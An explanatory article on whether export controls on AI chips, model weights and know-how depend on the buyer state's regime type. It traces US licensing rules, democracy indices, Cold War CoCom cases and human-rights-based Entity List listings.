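# Regime Type and Values in Export Controls on AI Chips, Models and Know-How

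## What does it mean to restrict AI exports by regime type?

An export control is a legal requirement to get an export licence from the government before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Governments first wrote them for weapons and later extended them to dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. Since October 2022 the United States has applied them to the advanced chips that developers use to train and run AI models, mainly to keep those chips out of China.

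Regime type is a state's form of government. Political scientists commonly distinguish liberal democracies, electoral democracies, electoral autocracies and closed autocracies. A government restricts exports by regime type when it treats an order less favorably because the buyer's state is an autocracy, and would treat the same order more favorably if that state held free elections. The United States blocks many chip sales to China, an autocracy. If it does so because China is a military rival, it isn't restricting exports by regime type, since it would also block sales to a democratic China with the same navy.

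The United States has the most elaborate export controls of the allied chip-making countries. Its allies mostly lack equivalents of its main tools, according to *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export*, a survey by the Washington think tank CSIS.

### From an order to a licence

Suppose a Californian company has an order for 5,000 top-end AI chips from a cloud-computing firm abroad, which will install them in a new data centre. The seller has to work through the Export Administration Regulations, the rulebook of an agency in the US Commerce Department. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 732*, the introduction to those regulations, five facts settle the seller's duties: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and what else they do. (The last of these covers conduct such as financing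 or freight forwarding for a weapons project.)

The seller first looks for the chip on the Commerce Control List, where advanced AI chips have the code 3A090 and computers containing them have the code 4A090. A chip made abroad, in Taiwan for example, can still come under the US regulations if it contains more than a set share of controlled US content or is the direct product of US technology.

The seller then checks the destination. Most entries on the list give one or more reasons for control, such as national security or missile technology, which the seller looks up on a Country Chart. An X in the cell means that a shipment to that country needs a licence. Some entries specify the destinations directly instead of using the chart. For AI chips, the licence requirement depends on the buyer's headquarters as well as the data centre's location. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance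 Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that the seller also needs a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in a state under a US arms embargo. This requirement covers a Beijing company's subsidiary in Singapore even if the chips never leave Singapore.

The seller then checks the buyer against the Entity List, which names foreign organisations, and some bare addresses, that need a licence to receive specified items. Bureau of Industry and Security rules reserve the list for parties that officials reasonably believe are involved, or pose a significant risk of becoming involved, in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, joined where appropriate by the Treasury, decides which parties to list. A listing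 creates a licence requirement rather than a flat ban. It also removes nearly all licence exceptions and sets the policy officials follow when reviewing applications. It applies to the organisation, not its government, so a company in a democracy can be listed.

The intended use of an export can by itself trigger a licence requirement. End-use rules once covered little beyond weapons of mass destruction. According to CSIS, the bureau extended them in October 2022 to the production of advanced chips in China. In November 2026 it added data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies from arms-embargoed states.

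If the order needs a licence, the seller may still find an exception, a standing permission that replaces the individual licence. Here the country groups come in. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740—Country Groups* sorts the world into lettered lists, and their headings reveal what the sorting is about:

- Group A has subgroups for members of the international arrangements on conventional arms and dual-use goods, missiles, chemical and biological weapons, and nuclear supply. Its subgroup A:5, the most favoured, has no descriptive heading at all.
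- Group B is a long list of ordinary destinations.
- Group D has subgroups for national security, nuclear, chemical and biological, and missile concerns, and D:5 for states under a US arms embargo.
- Group E holds states that Washington regards as supporters of terrorism or has placed under a unilateral embargo.

No heading mentions democracy. The groups also overlap, since Israel and Taiwan each appear in both A and D. Group B contains Denmark and Saudi Arabia, which are near opposite ends of the usual democracy rankings, and a rule in the Federal Register (2026) added the United Arab Emirates, a monarchy, to A:5. A country's membership can change even when its regime does not. The law firm Fenwick's *Regulatory Impact of Arms Embargo Country Designations* explains that D:5 follows the State Department's embargo list automatically. When the State Department took Cambodia off that list in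 November 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) only had to update its own table to match, which it did three months later.

If no exception fits, the seller applies for a license and officials decide. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 750*, they have 90 days to resolve the application or refer it to the President. Within the first nine days, the bureau approves the application, signals that it intends to refuse, or sends it to other departments. Defense, Energy and State may review any application. Each has 30 days to recommend approval, with or without conditions, or denial, and a department that misses the deadline is treated as having no objection. If the departments disagree, the application goes to a committee whose chair decides. It can then go to a committee that votes, to a board chaired by the Secretary of Commerce, and finally to the President. Time spent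 on some steps doesn't count toward the deadlines, including checks on whether the buyer is reliable and requests for assurances from the buyer's government about how the buyer will use the goods.

The rules usually give officials a review policy for deciding licence applications. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless the applicant shows a strong reason to grant the licence. Under case-by-case review, they weigh the particulars of each application. Which policy applies can matter more than the licence requirement itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved Nvidia's H200 chip and its equivalents from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China and Macau, subject to conditions. This changed sellers' chance of getting a licence, though they still needed one.

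If the bureau intends to refuse a licence for the 5,000 chips, it must tell the seller in writing, and the seller has 20 days to respond. An approved licence covers only the items, uses and parties in the application, so the cloud firm cannot simply pass the chips to a sister company.

### What a government can stop at the border

Chips are one of several things that carry AI capability abroad, and they are the easiest to control. A shipment of five thousand fills crates and comes with an invoice and a customs declaration. The buyer cannot copy the chips and can get replacements from only a very few suppliers. Chipmakers also depend on a small number of equipment suppliers. CSIS notes that one Dutch company, ASML, is the only maker of the latest lithography machines for producing cutting-edge chips.

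Model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, have none of these properties. They are a file that costs almost nothing to copy, and anyone who has it can run the model. In January 2025, the United States introduced controls on the weights of some advanced models as part of a worldwide licensing scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule. An adjustable threshold based on computing power determined which models the rule covered, according to *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the scheme. In November 2026 it removed the weights category, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) reports.

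In remote computing, only a customer's instructions and the results cross the border, so a company that cannot import the chips can rent time on them in a third country. The law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this gap to an advisory opinion of January 2009, in which the bureau concluded that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the regulations. The November 2026 rule narrows the gap but leaves much of the old opinion standing, because it puts the licence requirement on the chips rather than on remote access itself. A seller needs permission if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre serving arms-embargoed customers on a large scale.

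Know-how is the hardest to control. The regulations cover technology as well as goods, and treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as a "deemed export", so a conversation in a California laboratory can need a licence. But they generally do not cover published technology, and much AI research is public. A government can also restrict what its own people do. In October 2022 the bureau told American citizens and companies that they needed a licence to support advanced chip production in China, even where no controlled American item was involved.

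The view that controls should target hardware is older than the chip rules, but it did not at first extend to chips. In an early paper, *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, Georgetown University's CSET advised against controlling general-purpose AI software, untrained algorithms and non-military datasets, and favoured controls on chipmaking equipment. It called chips themselves "not yet a promising target", because a country cut off from chips but not from equipment would learn to make its own. The United States restricted both in October 2022. Even hardware is only relatively easy to control. The November 2026 rule extended licence requirements to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, and the bureau gave diversion, the passing of chips from an approved recipient to a forbidden one, as its reason.

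### Four tests, three buyers

Somewhere in this procedure a government has to decide what counts against a buyer. It can apply four different tests:

- Under a **status test**, officials ask whether the recipient state is democratic, whatever the buyer will do with the item.
- Under a **conduct test**, they ask whether the item is likely to serve repression or other human rights abuse.
- Under a **security test**, they ask whether the item would strengthen a military threat, or whether someone would divert it to one.
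- Under an **alignment test**, they ask whether the recipient is an ally or partner of the exporting state.

Three hypothetical buyers each order 5,000 chips. The first, a telecoms company in an allied democracy, serves banks and hospitals. The second is a state-owned cloud firm in an allied monarchy with no elected government. The monarchy hosts the exporting country's air bases and lets that country's inspectors count the chips, but the firm's customers will include the interior ministry, which reads dissidents' messages. The third, a private cloud firm in a democracy with no alliances, serves universities and start-ups and plans to rent a third of its capacity to a company with ties to a rival power's army.

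| Buyer | Status | Conduct | Security | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allied democracy | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Allied monarchy | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Non-aligned democracy | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |

The allied democracy gets its chips under all four tests, so its approval doesn't show which test the exporter is using. Many real licensing decisions are like this because most American allies are democracies, so a long list of approved democracies is weak evidence that anyone checked for democracy. Decisions about the other two buyers are more informative. An exporter that supplies the monarchy and refuses the non-aligned democracy is not applying a status test, or at least is letting something else override it.

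The table doesn't show how the tests differ when the facts of the deal change. Suppose the licence bars the interior ministry from the monarchy's data centre, and inspectors can verify that. The monarchy's firm now passes the conduct test, but it still fails the status test whatever it promises, because that test applies to the state. Likewise, the non-aligned democracy's firm can pass the security test by dropping its troublesome tenant, but it still fails the alignment test because its country remains outside the alliance. Buyers can negotiate ways to meet conduct and security tests, but they mostly can't do so for status and alignment tests, short of a revolution or a treaty. This makes status and alignment tests simpler to administer but blunter.

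The conduct test can also block exports to a democracy. If the allied telecoms company's main customer were a police force that used face recognition to track peaceful protesters, the order would fail the conduct test even though it passed the status test.

### Who counts as a democracy?

To apply a status test, officials need a list of democracies, and the likeliest sources are two organisations that score countries every year.

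Varieties of Democracy, or V-Dem, is a research project at the University of Gothenburg. V-Dem gathers ratings from experts on each country and combines them in a statistical model. As Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy Report 2026*, explain, its Electoral Democracy Index covers the quality of elections together with freedom of expression, the media and association. Its Liberal Democracy Index adds checks on the executive, the rule of law and civil liberties. Both run from 0 to 1. A separate scheme, Regimes of the World, turns V-Dem's data into four categories:

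- In a **closed autocracy**, citizens cannot choose the chief executive or the legislature in multi-party elections.
- An **electoral autocracy** holds multi-party elections, but they are not free and fair, or the country scores 0.5 or less on the Electoral Democracy Index.
- An **electoral democracy** has free and fair multi-party elections and scores above 0.5.
- A **liberal democracy** meets those conditions and also scores above 0.8 on the liberal component, the part of the data about rights and checks on power. It needs high expert ratings for access to justice and for transparent laws as well.

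Nord and colleagues count 87 democracies and 92 autocracies at the end of 2025. The analysis site Re: Russia breaks the same data down into 56 electoral democracies, 57 electoral autocracies and 35 closed autocracies, which leaves 31 liberal democracies.

Freedom House, an American non-profit organisation, uses a different scale. Its analysts score each country on 10 questions about political rights and 15 about civil liberties, with up to four points per question and a maximum of 100. Freedom House then uses the scores to rate the country Free, Partly Free or Not Free. Reports often present the two sources together. For example, the Congressional Research Service's *Democracy in Latin America and the Caribbean* (2025) compiles them with two other indices.

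The categories do not line up, and an exporter would have to choose. Nord and colleagues place India among the autocracies. Freedom House moved India from Free to Partly Free in 2021, and on that rating a ban on sales to Not Free states would leave an Indian buyer untouched, while a rule that required a V-Dem democracy would exclude it. Where the line falls within one source matters just as much. The United States fell from 0.75 to 0.57 on the Liberal Democracy Index between 2024 and 2025, according to V-Dem, and lost its place among the liberal democracies. It remains an electoral democracy, with 0.74 on the electoral index. An American rule that reserved chips for liberal democracies would therefore set a standard that the United States itself did not meet. V-Dem also cautions that it measures its indices with uncertainty, which is awkward for a licensing officer with a country at 0.51.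 (Scholars dispute some of the scores too.)

### Reasons and criteria

The reasons officials give for export controls in speeches and press releases need not match the criteria that licensing officers apply. In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then Secretary of Commerce, said of China and AI, "No way are we going to let them catch up." This helps explain the policy, but a licensing officer could not use it to decide on a given order. For the November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives the aim as keeping sensitive technology from uses that threaten national security. The rule's criterion is narrower and more mechanical, based on where the data centre's customers have their headquarters and how much computing power they get.

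The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind the regulations, counts "the protection of human rights and the promotion of democracy" among American foreign policy interests, as *Dual-Use Technology and U.S. Export Controls* (2023), a paper from the think tank CNAS, points out. The paper also notes that the National Security Advisor and the Treasury Secretary at the time both named national security as the main driver of the controls. The phrase in the Act has legal standing that a speech lacks, but it is a statement of purpose and does not by itself direct anyone to refuse a sale to a monarchy.

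The refusal notice can help distinguish a status criterion from a security criterion, because the bureau must cite the statutory and regulatory basis for a denial, as must any department that recommends one. A provision about how the monarchy's rulers hold power would be a status criterion if officials could cite it to refuse the 5,000 chips. If they could cite only a provision about diversion, they would be applying a security criterion, regardless of what a minister had said about freedom.

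This check has limits. Regime type can enter earlier, when officials draw up a list. The licensing officer sees only that a country is in D:5, but the State Department may have imposed the embargo because of what that country's government did to its own people. A government may also write a rule about status when its concern is conduct, because it believes autocracies are more likely to misuse the chips. Case-by-case review also leaves room for considerations that no rule mentions. The bureau must give the applicant its specific reasons only to the extent consistent with national security and foreign policy, so a refused buyer may learn which regulation applied but not what decided the case.

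## When was computing technology withheld because of who governed the recipient?

For most of the Cold War, the states that could not freely buy Western computers were communist dictatorships, and most were also military rivals of the sellers. The status, security and alignment tests produce different results only in less typical cases, such as a communist state that quarrelled with Moscow or an anti-communist state whose police enforced racial laws.

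### The committee in Paris

From January 1950 the United States and its allies coordinated their export controls through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), written for the US Congress, describes CoCom as an informal body with no treaty and probably no written agreement. Delegates in Paris kept three lists, for munitions, atomic energy, and industrial goods with military potential. Most of the arguments were about the industrial list, which included computers. A member that wanted to sell an embargoed item needed all the others to agree to an exception.

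CoCom members usually approved requests to sell controlled goods to communist countries. In 1977 they considered 1,087 requests, approved 836 and rejected 31. The United States objected to 30 of the 31 they rejected. Computers made up 63 percent of the value of the approved sales. Communist rule therefore meant that a sale had to be reviewed, but it did not determine the outcome. American reviewers considered the machine's specifications, the proposed use and user, and whether the buyer could get something similar outside CoCom.

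According to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), the early controls were part of a strategy to contain Communist expansion. The report quotes the official case for the US Export Control Act of 1949, which cited the "growing concern of democratic nations over the policies of the Eastern European nations". Here the democracies are the exporters, and their stated concern is the recipients' policies rather than their elections.

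CoCom's own members did not have to be democracies either. Portugal joined in 1952 under António Salazar's dictatorship, and Greece remained a member under military rule from 1967 to 1974. Both belonged to NATO, the Western military alliance. Sweden and Switzerland were democracies but stayed out to protect their neutrality.

### Communist states on easier terms

Josip Broz Tito's Yugoslavia was a one-party communist state that broke with Stalin in 1948 and never joined the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet military alliance. A U.S. House of Representatives report lists CoCom's targets as the Soviet Union, the other Warsaw Pact nations and China. Yugoslavia was not among them, and Washington treated most sales there much like sales to non-communist countries. Tito had not held free elections, but he had shown that a communist government could stay out of Moscow's control, which Western governments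 wanted to encourage.

CoCom kept its restrictions on Albania even after the country left the Warsaw Pact in 1968 and later fell out with China. Leaving the Soviet camp was evidently not enough to escape the controls. Tito's Yugoslavia had also built working relations with the West, which Albania's rulers refused to do.

China is a better test because the same party governed throughout while the allies both tightened and loosened controls on it. During the Korean War they set up a separate committee for trade with China and North Korea, and for a time it was stricter than CoCom was with the Soviet Union. They dropped this "China differential" in 1957. By 1979 China and the Soviet Union faced the same CoCom controls, and some allies wanted to keep it that way. West German officials told the Office of Technology Assessment that CoCom might disintegrate if China received better terms than other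 controlled countries. French officials thought special treatment would make a mockery of the security interests CoCom was supposed to protect.

Although China was communist, it got better terms than the Soviet bloc because it was a counterweight to Moscow. In 1983 the Reagan administration moved China into the country group that held most non-communist states. *Allies Agree to Restrict Computer Sales to East Bloc* reported in 1984 that the allies were tightening computer sales to the Soviet bloc at about the same time. In 1985 CoCom approved faster handling of exception requests for China, according to the National Academies.

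China got this easier treatment for technology below a limit that officials called the "green line", and the concession was substantial. A speaker at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, estimated that export controls covered about $80 billion of American sales in 1985, 70 percent of which involved technology below the old green line. So in about thirty years, without holding a free election, China went from worse treatment than the Soviet Union to equal and then better treatment.

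The U.S. *Export Administration Act of 1979* barred officials applying national security controls from setting policy "exclusively on the basis of a country's Communist or non-Communist status". They also had to consider the country's present and potential relationship with the United States, its relationship with friendly and hostile countries, and its ability and willingness to control re-exports. The word "exclusively" meant that communist status could still be one factor. But communist states are a much narrower category than autocracies, which also include military juntas and absolute monarchies.

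### A computer for TASS

In 1978 the Soviet news agency TASS chose computers from the American manufacturer Sperry Univac for a message-switching network that would serve TASS and foreign reporters at the 1980 Moscow Olympics. Allen (1978) reported on 11 July, in *Sperry Univac Computers Might Carry News of Moscow Olympics*, that Defense Department and CIA officials were worried about military adaptations, since the same network could also route orders. A trade weekly nevertheless expected Washington to approve the sale with safeguards. Soviet officials argued that the United States could not logically demand better conditions for Western reporters in Moscow while refusing TASS a better news system.

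Days later, Soviet courts convicted the dissidents Alexander Ginzburg and Anatoly Shcharansky, and President Jimmy Carter cancelled the sale. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Carter Takes Economic Action Against the Soviet Union* describes the decision as retaliation for convictions that violated the Helsinki Accord, a 1975 East–West agreement with human rights provisions. Carter also required licenses for exports of oil technology to the Soviet Union.

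The Soviet government was no less democratic at the end of July than at the beginning, so regime type cannot explain why the expected approval turned into a refusal. A conduct test doesn't explain it either, because Carter objected to the trials, not to anything TASS would do with the computer. He was punishing the government for behaviour unrelated to the computer, which none of the four tests covers.

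Washington had refused the Soviet Union a computer a year before the TASS dispute, which Time covers in *Is trade a good weapon?*, but that earlier refusal was on security grounds. Control Data, another American manufacturer, wanted to sell its $13 million Cyber 76 for weather research in Moscow. Time reported that a related model, the Cyber 74, processed surveillance data and deciphered codes for the US military. Defense Department scientists objected to the sale, and the Commerce Department refused the licence.

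Carter's advisers disagreed about whether punishing Moscow would work. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the National Security Adviser, and hard-liners in Congress believed that Soviet dependence on American technology gave Washington leverage. Juanita Kreps, the Commerce Secretary, argued that a ban would hurt American business without softening Moscow's position, and the State Department and the Treasury agreed with her. One official asked Time whether the Russians would really free dissidents "over a computer that they could buy from the French".

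The West German and British governments discouraged their companies from bidding, but a French group won the TASS contract, worth about $20 million, with an Iris 80 computer from CII-Honeywell Bull. Sperry Univac had lost the order by the time Carter reversed his decision in April 1979. The refusal may have delayed TASS, since the French system was not due to be fully operational until 1981, after the Games. Moscow released Ginzburg in April 1979, but in a prisoner exchange for two convicted Soviet spies, and it held Shcharansky until 1986.

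The episode also irritated allies. West German law required the government to grant a licence unless it could show a real danger to national security, and the Foreign Ministry said publicly that Germany would never link exports to domestic developments in the Soviet Union. European firms often needed American permission to re-export goods with American parts, and German officials wanted the criteria for that permission to exclude the current state of Soviet human rights.

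Congress later made this kind of punishment harder to impose. The U.S. Code's *Foreign policy controls* (2000), which incorporates two decades of amendments, let a President impose a foreign policy control only after determining that it was likely to achieve its purpose, given what other countries could supply. If the target could buy elsewhere at little cost, the President was supposed to show displeasure in other ways first, such as making public statements or withdrawing an ambassador.

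### South Africa's police and pass offices

South Africa's apartheid government was anti-communist and leaned toward the West, so it would have passed a test of geopolitical alignment, but it denied the vote to the black majority. In November 1977, after the activist Steve Biko died in police custody and the government banned opposition groups, the UN Security Council imposed a mandatory arms embargo. In February 1978 the US Commerce Department went further and barred exports of American goods, including computers, to the South African military and police. Other government bodies could still get computers if licensing officers judged that the machines would not be used to support apartheid.

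The ban left large gaps. Private companies could still buy, and some worked for the state. The ban also didn't cover computers made abroad without American technology. The British manufacturer ICL had supplied machines for the pass system, through which officials controlled where black South Africans could live and work. In 1982 the Reagan administration loosened the ban.

The United States tightened its controls on computer exports to South Africa again as protest grew in both countries. Ronald Reagan's Executive Order 12532 of September 1985 barred computer exports to South Africa's military, police, prisons, security agencies, state arms company and the bodies that enforced apartheid, including those that administered the pass system. Congress put a similar list into the Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act of 1986, which it passed over Reagan's veto.

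These were mostly conduct tests. A South African bank could receive a computer that the pass office could not, although both were in the same undemocratic state. But conduct and form of government overlapped, because sorting people by race was both the basis of the regime and the job its agencies wanted computers for. Congress also made lifting the wider sanctions conditional on changes in how South Africa was governed, including freeing Nelson Mandela, legalising political parties for all races, and negotiating with representatives of the black majority.

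The evidence that the computer ban achieved much is weak. South Africa abolished the pass laws in mid-1986, some months before Congress passed the Act, and by then it faced a township uprising and a debt crisis. After IBM sold its South African subsidiary, the new local owner kept selling IBM products. The ban probably made work harder for the police's computer departments, but even that effect is difficult to separate from the effects of lost foreign loans and the other sanctions of the same years.

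### China after Tiananmen

In June 1989 the Chinese army killed protesters in Beijing while clearing Tiananmen Square. President George H. W. Bush suspended arms sales the next day, and in February 1990 Congress wrote broader sanctions into law. The law suspended licences for weapons, police equipment and American satellites that Chinese rockets would launch. It also directed the President to seek a halt to further loosening of CoCom's controls on China. The President could end the measures by reporting progress on political reform, including the release of political prisoners and greater freedom of expression, or by finding that the national interest required it.

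The CoCom provision therefore stopped China's terms from improving but didn't take away the ones it had. A briefing from Britain's Foreign and Commonwealth Office, FCO (1992), records that China still benefited from the green line three years after the killings. The Americans were by then proposing to end its advantage by giving better treatment to the republics of the former Soviet Union. British officials objected that this was political rather than strategic and had no place in CoCom. (They were also looking after Hong Kong, which had an interest in looser controls on China.)

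The Soviet Union had received easier terms after its relations with Washington changed, but before it had a democratic government. In the summer of 1989, a few months before the Berlin Wall fell, Washington cleared the sale of desktop computers ten times as powerful as those it had previously allowed without special approval, according to Time's *O.K. to Log On, Comrades*. In August 1990 it licensed the sale of six Control Data mainframes, worth $32 million, to study the safety of Soviet nuclear reactors. Control Data said these were the most powerful computers the West had ever sent there, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. OKs Mainframe Sale to Soviets* (1990).

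### Supercomputer tiers and the Wassenaar Arrangement

CoCom's members dissolved it in March 1994, and the United States then had to decide which countries could buy its fastest computers without a licence. In October 1995 the Clinton administration announced four tiers. Its aim was to keep powerful machines out of nuclear, missile and other military programmes without blocking sales of computers that were becoming ordinary commercial products:

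- Tier 1 held close allies such as Japan and the countries of Western Europe, which needed no individual licence.
- Tier 2 held countries of limited concern, including most of Latin America and Southeast Asia, and sellers needed a licence only for very fast machines.
- Tier 3 held China, Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and most of the Middle East, with lower thresholds, especially for military buyers.
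- Tier 4 held states such as Iran, Iraq and North Korea, which could buy almost nothing.

Indonesia was in Tier 2 while General Suharto ruled it. India, the world's largest democracy, was in Tier 3 with China and Israel. Neither India nor Israel had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A test based on regime type would have put India above Indonesia.

In 1996 the American manufacturer Silicon Graphics shipped computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory without a licence. Congress responded in 1997 by requiring exporters to give advance notice of many sales to Tier 3 countries. Meanwhile, ordinary computers kept exceeding the tiers' speed limits, so officials repeatedly raised the limits. The AI chip rule of January 2025 again sorted countries into tiers, this time three.

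CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, has no list of target countries. Founded by 33 states in 1996, it coordinates controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods. Russia and several other former CoCom targets were among the founders, so it could no longer be designed as one bloc against another. Its founding document provides that it "will not be directed against any state or group of states". Members aim to prevent destabilising build-ups of arms, and they can cooperate to keep goods from military buyers when a state's behaviour causes serious concern. Each member decides on its own licences, so the United States lost the veto it had often used in CoCom, and China, which never joined, could look for a willing seller among the members.

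### Regime type as a condition for lifting controls

No Western government in these cases refused computers simply because the buyer's state lacked free elections. Many autocracies, including Yugoslavia and Suharto's Indonesia, received them, and India's elections did not move it into a better tier. Geopolitical alignment and military risk explain more of these decisions, along with the occasional wish to punish a particular act.

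Regime type is still relevant because a state's alignment partly depends on who governs it. Western governments feared the Soviet Union partly because of its ideology. When Poland and Hungary replaced their communist rulers after 1989, they also left the Soviet alliance, so either change could explain their better treatment. Yugoslavia and China are stronger evidence for alignment because they fully or partly changed sides under the same ruling party, and the controls changed accordingly.

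The clearest references to political institutions are in the conditions for ending sanctions. South Africa had to open its politics to all races, and China had to show progress on political reform. In both cases, however, Congress acted only after the government had used violence against its own people. China had been just as undemocratic in 1985, when CoCom was speeding up the processing of Chinese orders.

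## What do today's export control laws say about human rights and democracy?

The main American export control statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, gives democracy a small place. Its policy statement, as printed in the U.S. Code, lists seven purposes for controls. Five concern security or defence, such as keeping items out of threatening military programmes and preserving American military superiority. The other two concern international commitments and foreign policy, and the Act mentions human rights and "the promotion of democracy" under foreign policy.

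The phrase "promoting democracy" describes what the United States is supposed to do, rather than who the buyers are. An official could promote democracy by supplying people who live under an autocracy as well as by refusing to supply their government. Congress did something like this in April 2024. When it extended controls on foreign-made goods going to Iran, it exempted some communications hardware, software and services, unless they were for users that the Iranian government owns or controls.

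The policy statement also allows officials to restrict an item for foreign policy reasons only as far as necessary to further that policy significantly, and only after considering the effect on the American economy. Congress added that controls imposed by only one country generally work less well when buyers can easily get the item elsewhere.

### From a government's record to an item's use

The regulations under the Act are more specific about human rights. *Crime control and detection*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires exporters to have a licence to send police equipment to most of the world, to support a policy "to promote the observance of human rights". This equipment includes fingerprint computers, police-model infrared viewers, water cannon and some shotguns. Devices for executing people need a licence for every destination, even Britain and Canada.

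For most of the other items, alliances decide which destinations need a licence, before any question about human rights arises. When the Commerce Department added water cannon to the controls in 2020, it exempted members of NATO and "certain other military allies". NATO includes Turkey, which V-Dem classes as an electoral autocracy, but not Costa Rica, a stable democracy with no army.

Officials apply the human rights test when they review an application. Until October 2020, they reviewed applications case by case and generally favoured approval, with two exceptions. One was civil disorder in the country or region, which can count against a democracy as easily as a dictatorship. The other, quoted by the law firm Steptoe, was "evidence that the government of the importing country may have violated" internationally recognised human rights. That wording was closer to a status test than anything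 in the current rule, because it concerned the state rather than the sale. But it still depended on a record of abuse rather than a form of government, so an elected government whose police tortured suspects would also have met the exception.

The Federal Register's *Amendment to Licensing Policy for Items Controlled for Crime Control Reasons* (2020) replaced this exception with a "risk that the items will be used to violate or abuse human rights". Suppose a bank wants a fingerprint system for its vaults, in a country whose government tortures prisoners. Under the old wording the government's record could sink the application. Under the new wording the bank has a good case if it can show that the system will stay in the bank. The change also made the rule stricter in one respect, since officials can now count abuses by private companies and other non-government buyers. (The bureau published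 its water cannon rule on the same day and described the licensing policy there in the old words, so the change was perhaps not at the front of every drafter's mind.)

The second half of the amendment matters more for AI. It extended human rights review to nearly all items that need a licence for some other reason, if the buyer could use them "specifically to violate or abuse human rights". Advanced AI chips are not on the crime control list, but many sales of them need a licence on other grounds, and this provision can apply to those sales. An officer reviewing the allied monarchy's order for 5,000 chips could therefore consider the interior ministry's plan to read dissidents' messages.

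The rules have two gaps. There is no application to review unless another part of the regulations requires a licence. The word "specifically" also fits a face-recognition package better than a general-purpose chip, which might be used both to forecast weather and to process intercepted messages.

The first gap has mattered in practice. An Associated Press investigation (Fortune, 2025) found that American companies "to a large degree designed and built China's surveillance state" over the past quarter century. They sold billions of dollars' worth of technology to Chinese police, government bodies and surveillance companies, despite repeated warnings from Congress and the press. For most of those years, human rights review covered only items on the crime control list, which doesn't include ordinary servers or database programs.

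### The Xinjiang listings

The Entity List attaches the licence requirement to the buyer, so officials can use it to restrict even ordinary goods. In October 2019 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) added 28 Chinese organisations over the repression of Uighurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang, in China's far west. Twenty were police bodies: the regional public security bureau, 18 local bureaus beneath it, and a police college. The other eight were companies, including the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua, the speech-recognition company iFlytek, and three of China's best-known developers of face recognition, SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu.

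The committee that decided on the listings found that the police bodies were engaging in activities contrary to American foreign policy interests, and that the companies were enabling those activities. It cited mass arbitrary detention and high-technology surveillance. It did not base the decision on national security, the reason officials have given for listing many other Chinese companies.

Sellers needed a licence to supply any of the 28 with anything subject to the US regulations, even goods that need no licence for an ordinary Chinese buyer. Officials would presume denial for all but a few items, such as medical products and protection against chemical agents, which they would review case by case. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, this appeared to be the first use of the list against companies accused of human rights violations that did not otherwise involve items under US control.

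These listings depend on an organisation's conduct rather than its country's form of government. Every Chinese company and police force operated under the same ruling party, but the committee listed only eight companies and the police of one province. By July 2024 the bureau had listed 103 organisations for human rights reasons.

### The 2024 proposals on police and face recognition

New police contractors can appear faster than a committee can vote to list them one by one. The statute already let the bureau control what Americans do for foreign military intelligence services. In December 2022 Congress extended that power to cover foreign "military, security, or intelligence services", which includes the police.

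In July 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed to use this power. Its draft had three main parts:

- Exporters would need a licence to send anything on the Commerce Control List to a "foreign-security end user" in country group D:5 or E (the embargo and terrorism lists).
- Americans would need a licence to support such bodies if the bureau had named them on the Entity List, even where no American goods were involved.
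- Face-recognition systems designed for mass surveillance and scanning crowds would join the crime control list. Systems that unlock a phone, a car or an office door would not.

The definition of a foreign-security end user covered any body at any level of government with authority to arrest, detain, monitor, search or use force, and contractors that did such work. The bureau gave prisons, labour camps and genomic data centres as examples, and exempted fire brigades and ambulance services. Officials would have reviewed each application for an "unacceptable risk" of human rights abuse and applied a presumption of denial where they found one.

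Under the draft, officials would have judged each sale by conduct, but an existing list of embargoed states determined whose police needed a licence. That list omitted some autocracies, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, so the general licence requirement would not have covered their interior ministries, although the bureau could still have named individual bodies there. *US Commerce Department Steps Up To Protect Human Rights* (Brody, 2024) mentions that the Emirates had hired former US government hackers to spy on journalists and political opponents.

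Brody, who works for Freedom House, supported the bureau's approach and did not ask it to use her organisation's country ratings to decide who gets a licence. She wanted the approach to cover other ways of identifying people at a distance, such as by voice or gait. She also asked for more frequent licensing statistics, with a breakdown for crime control items, so that outsiders could see what was going where.

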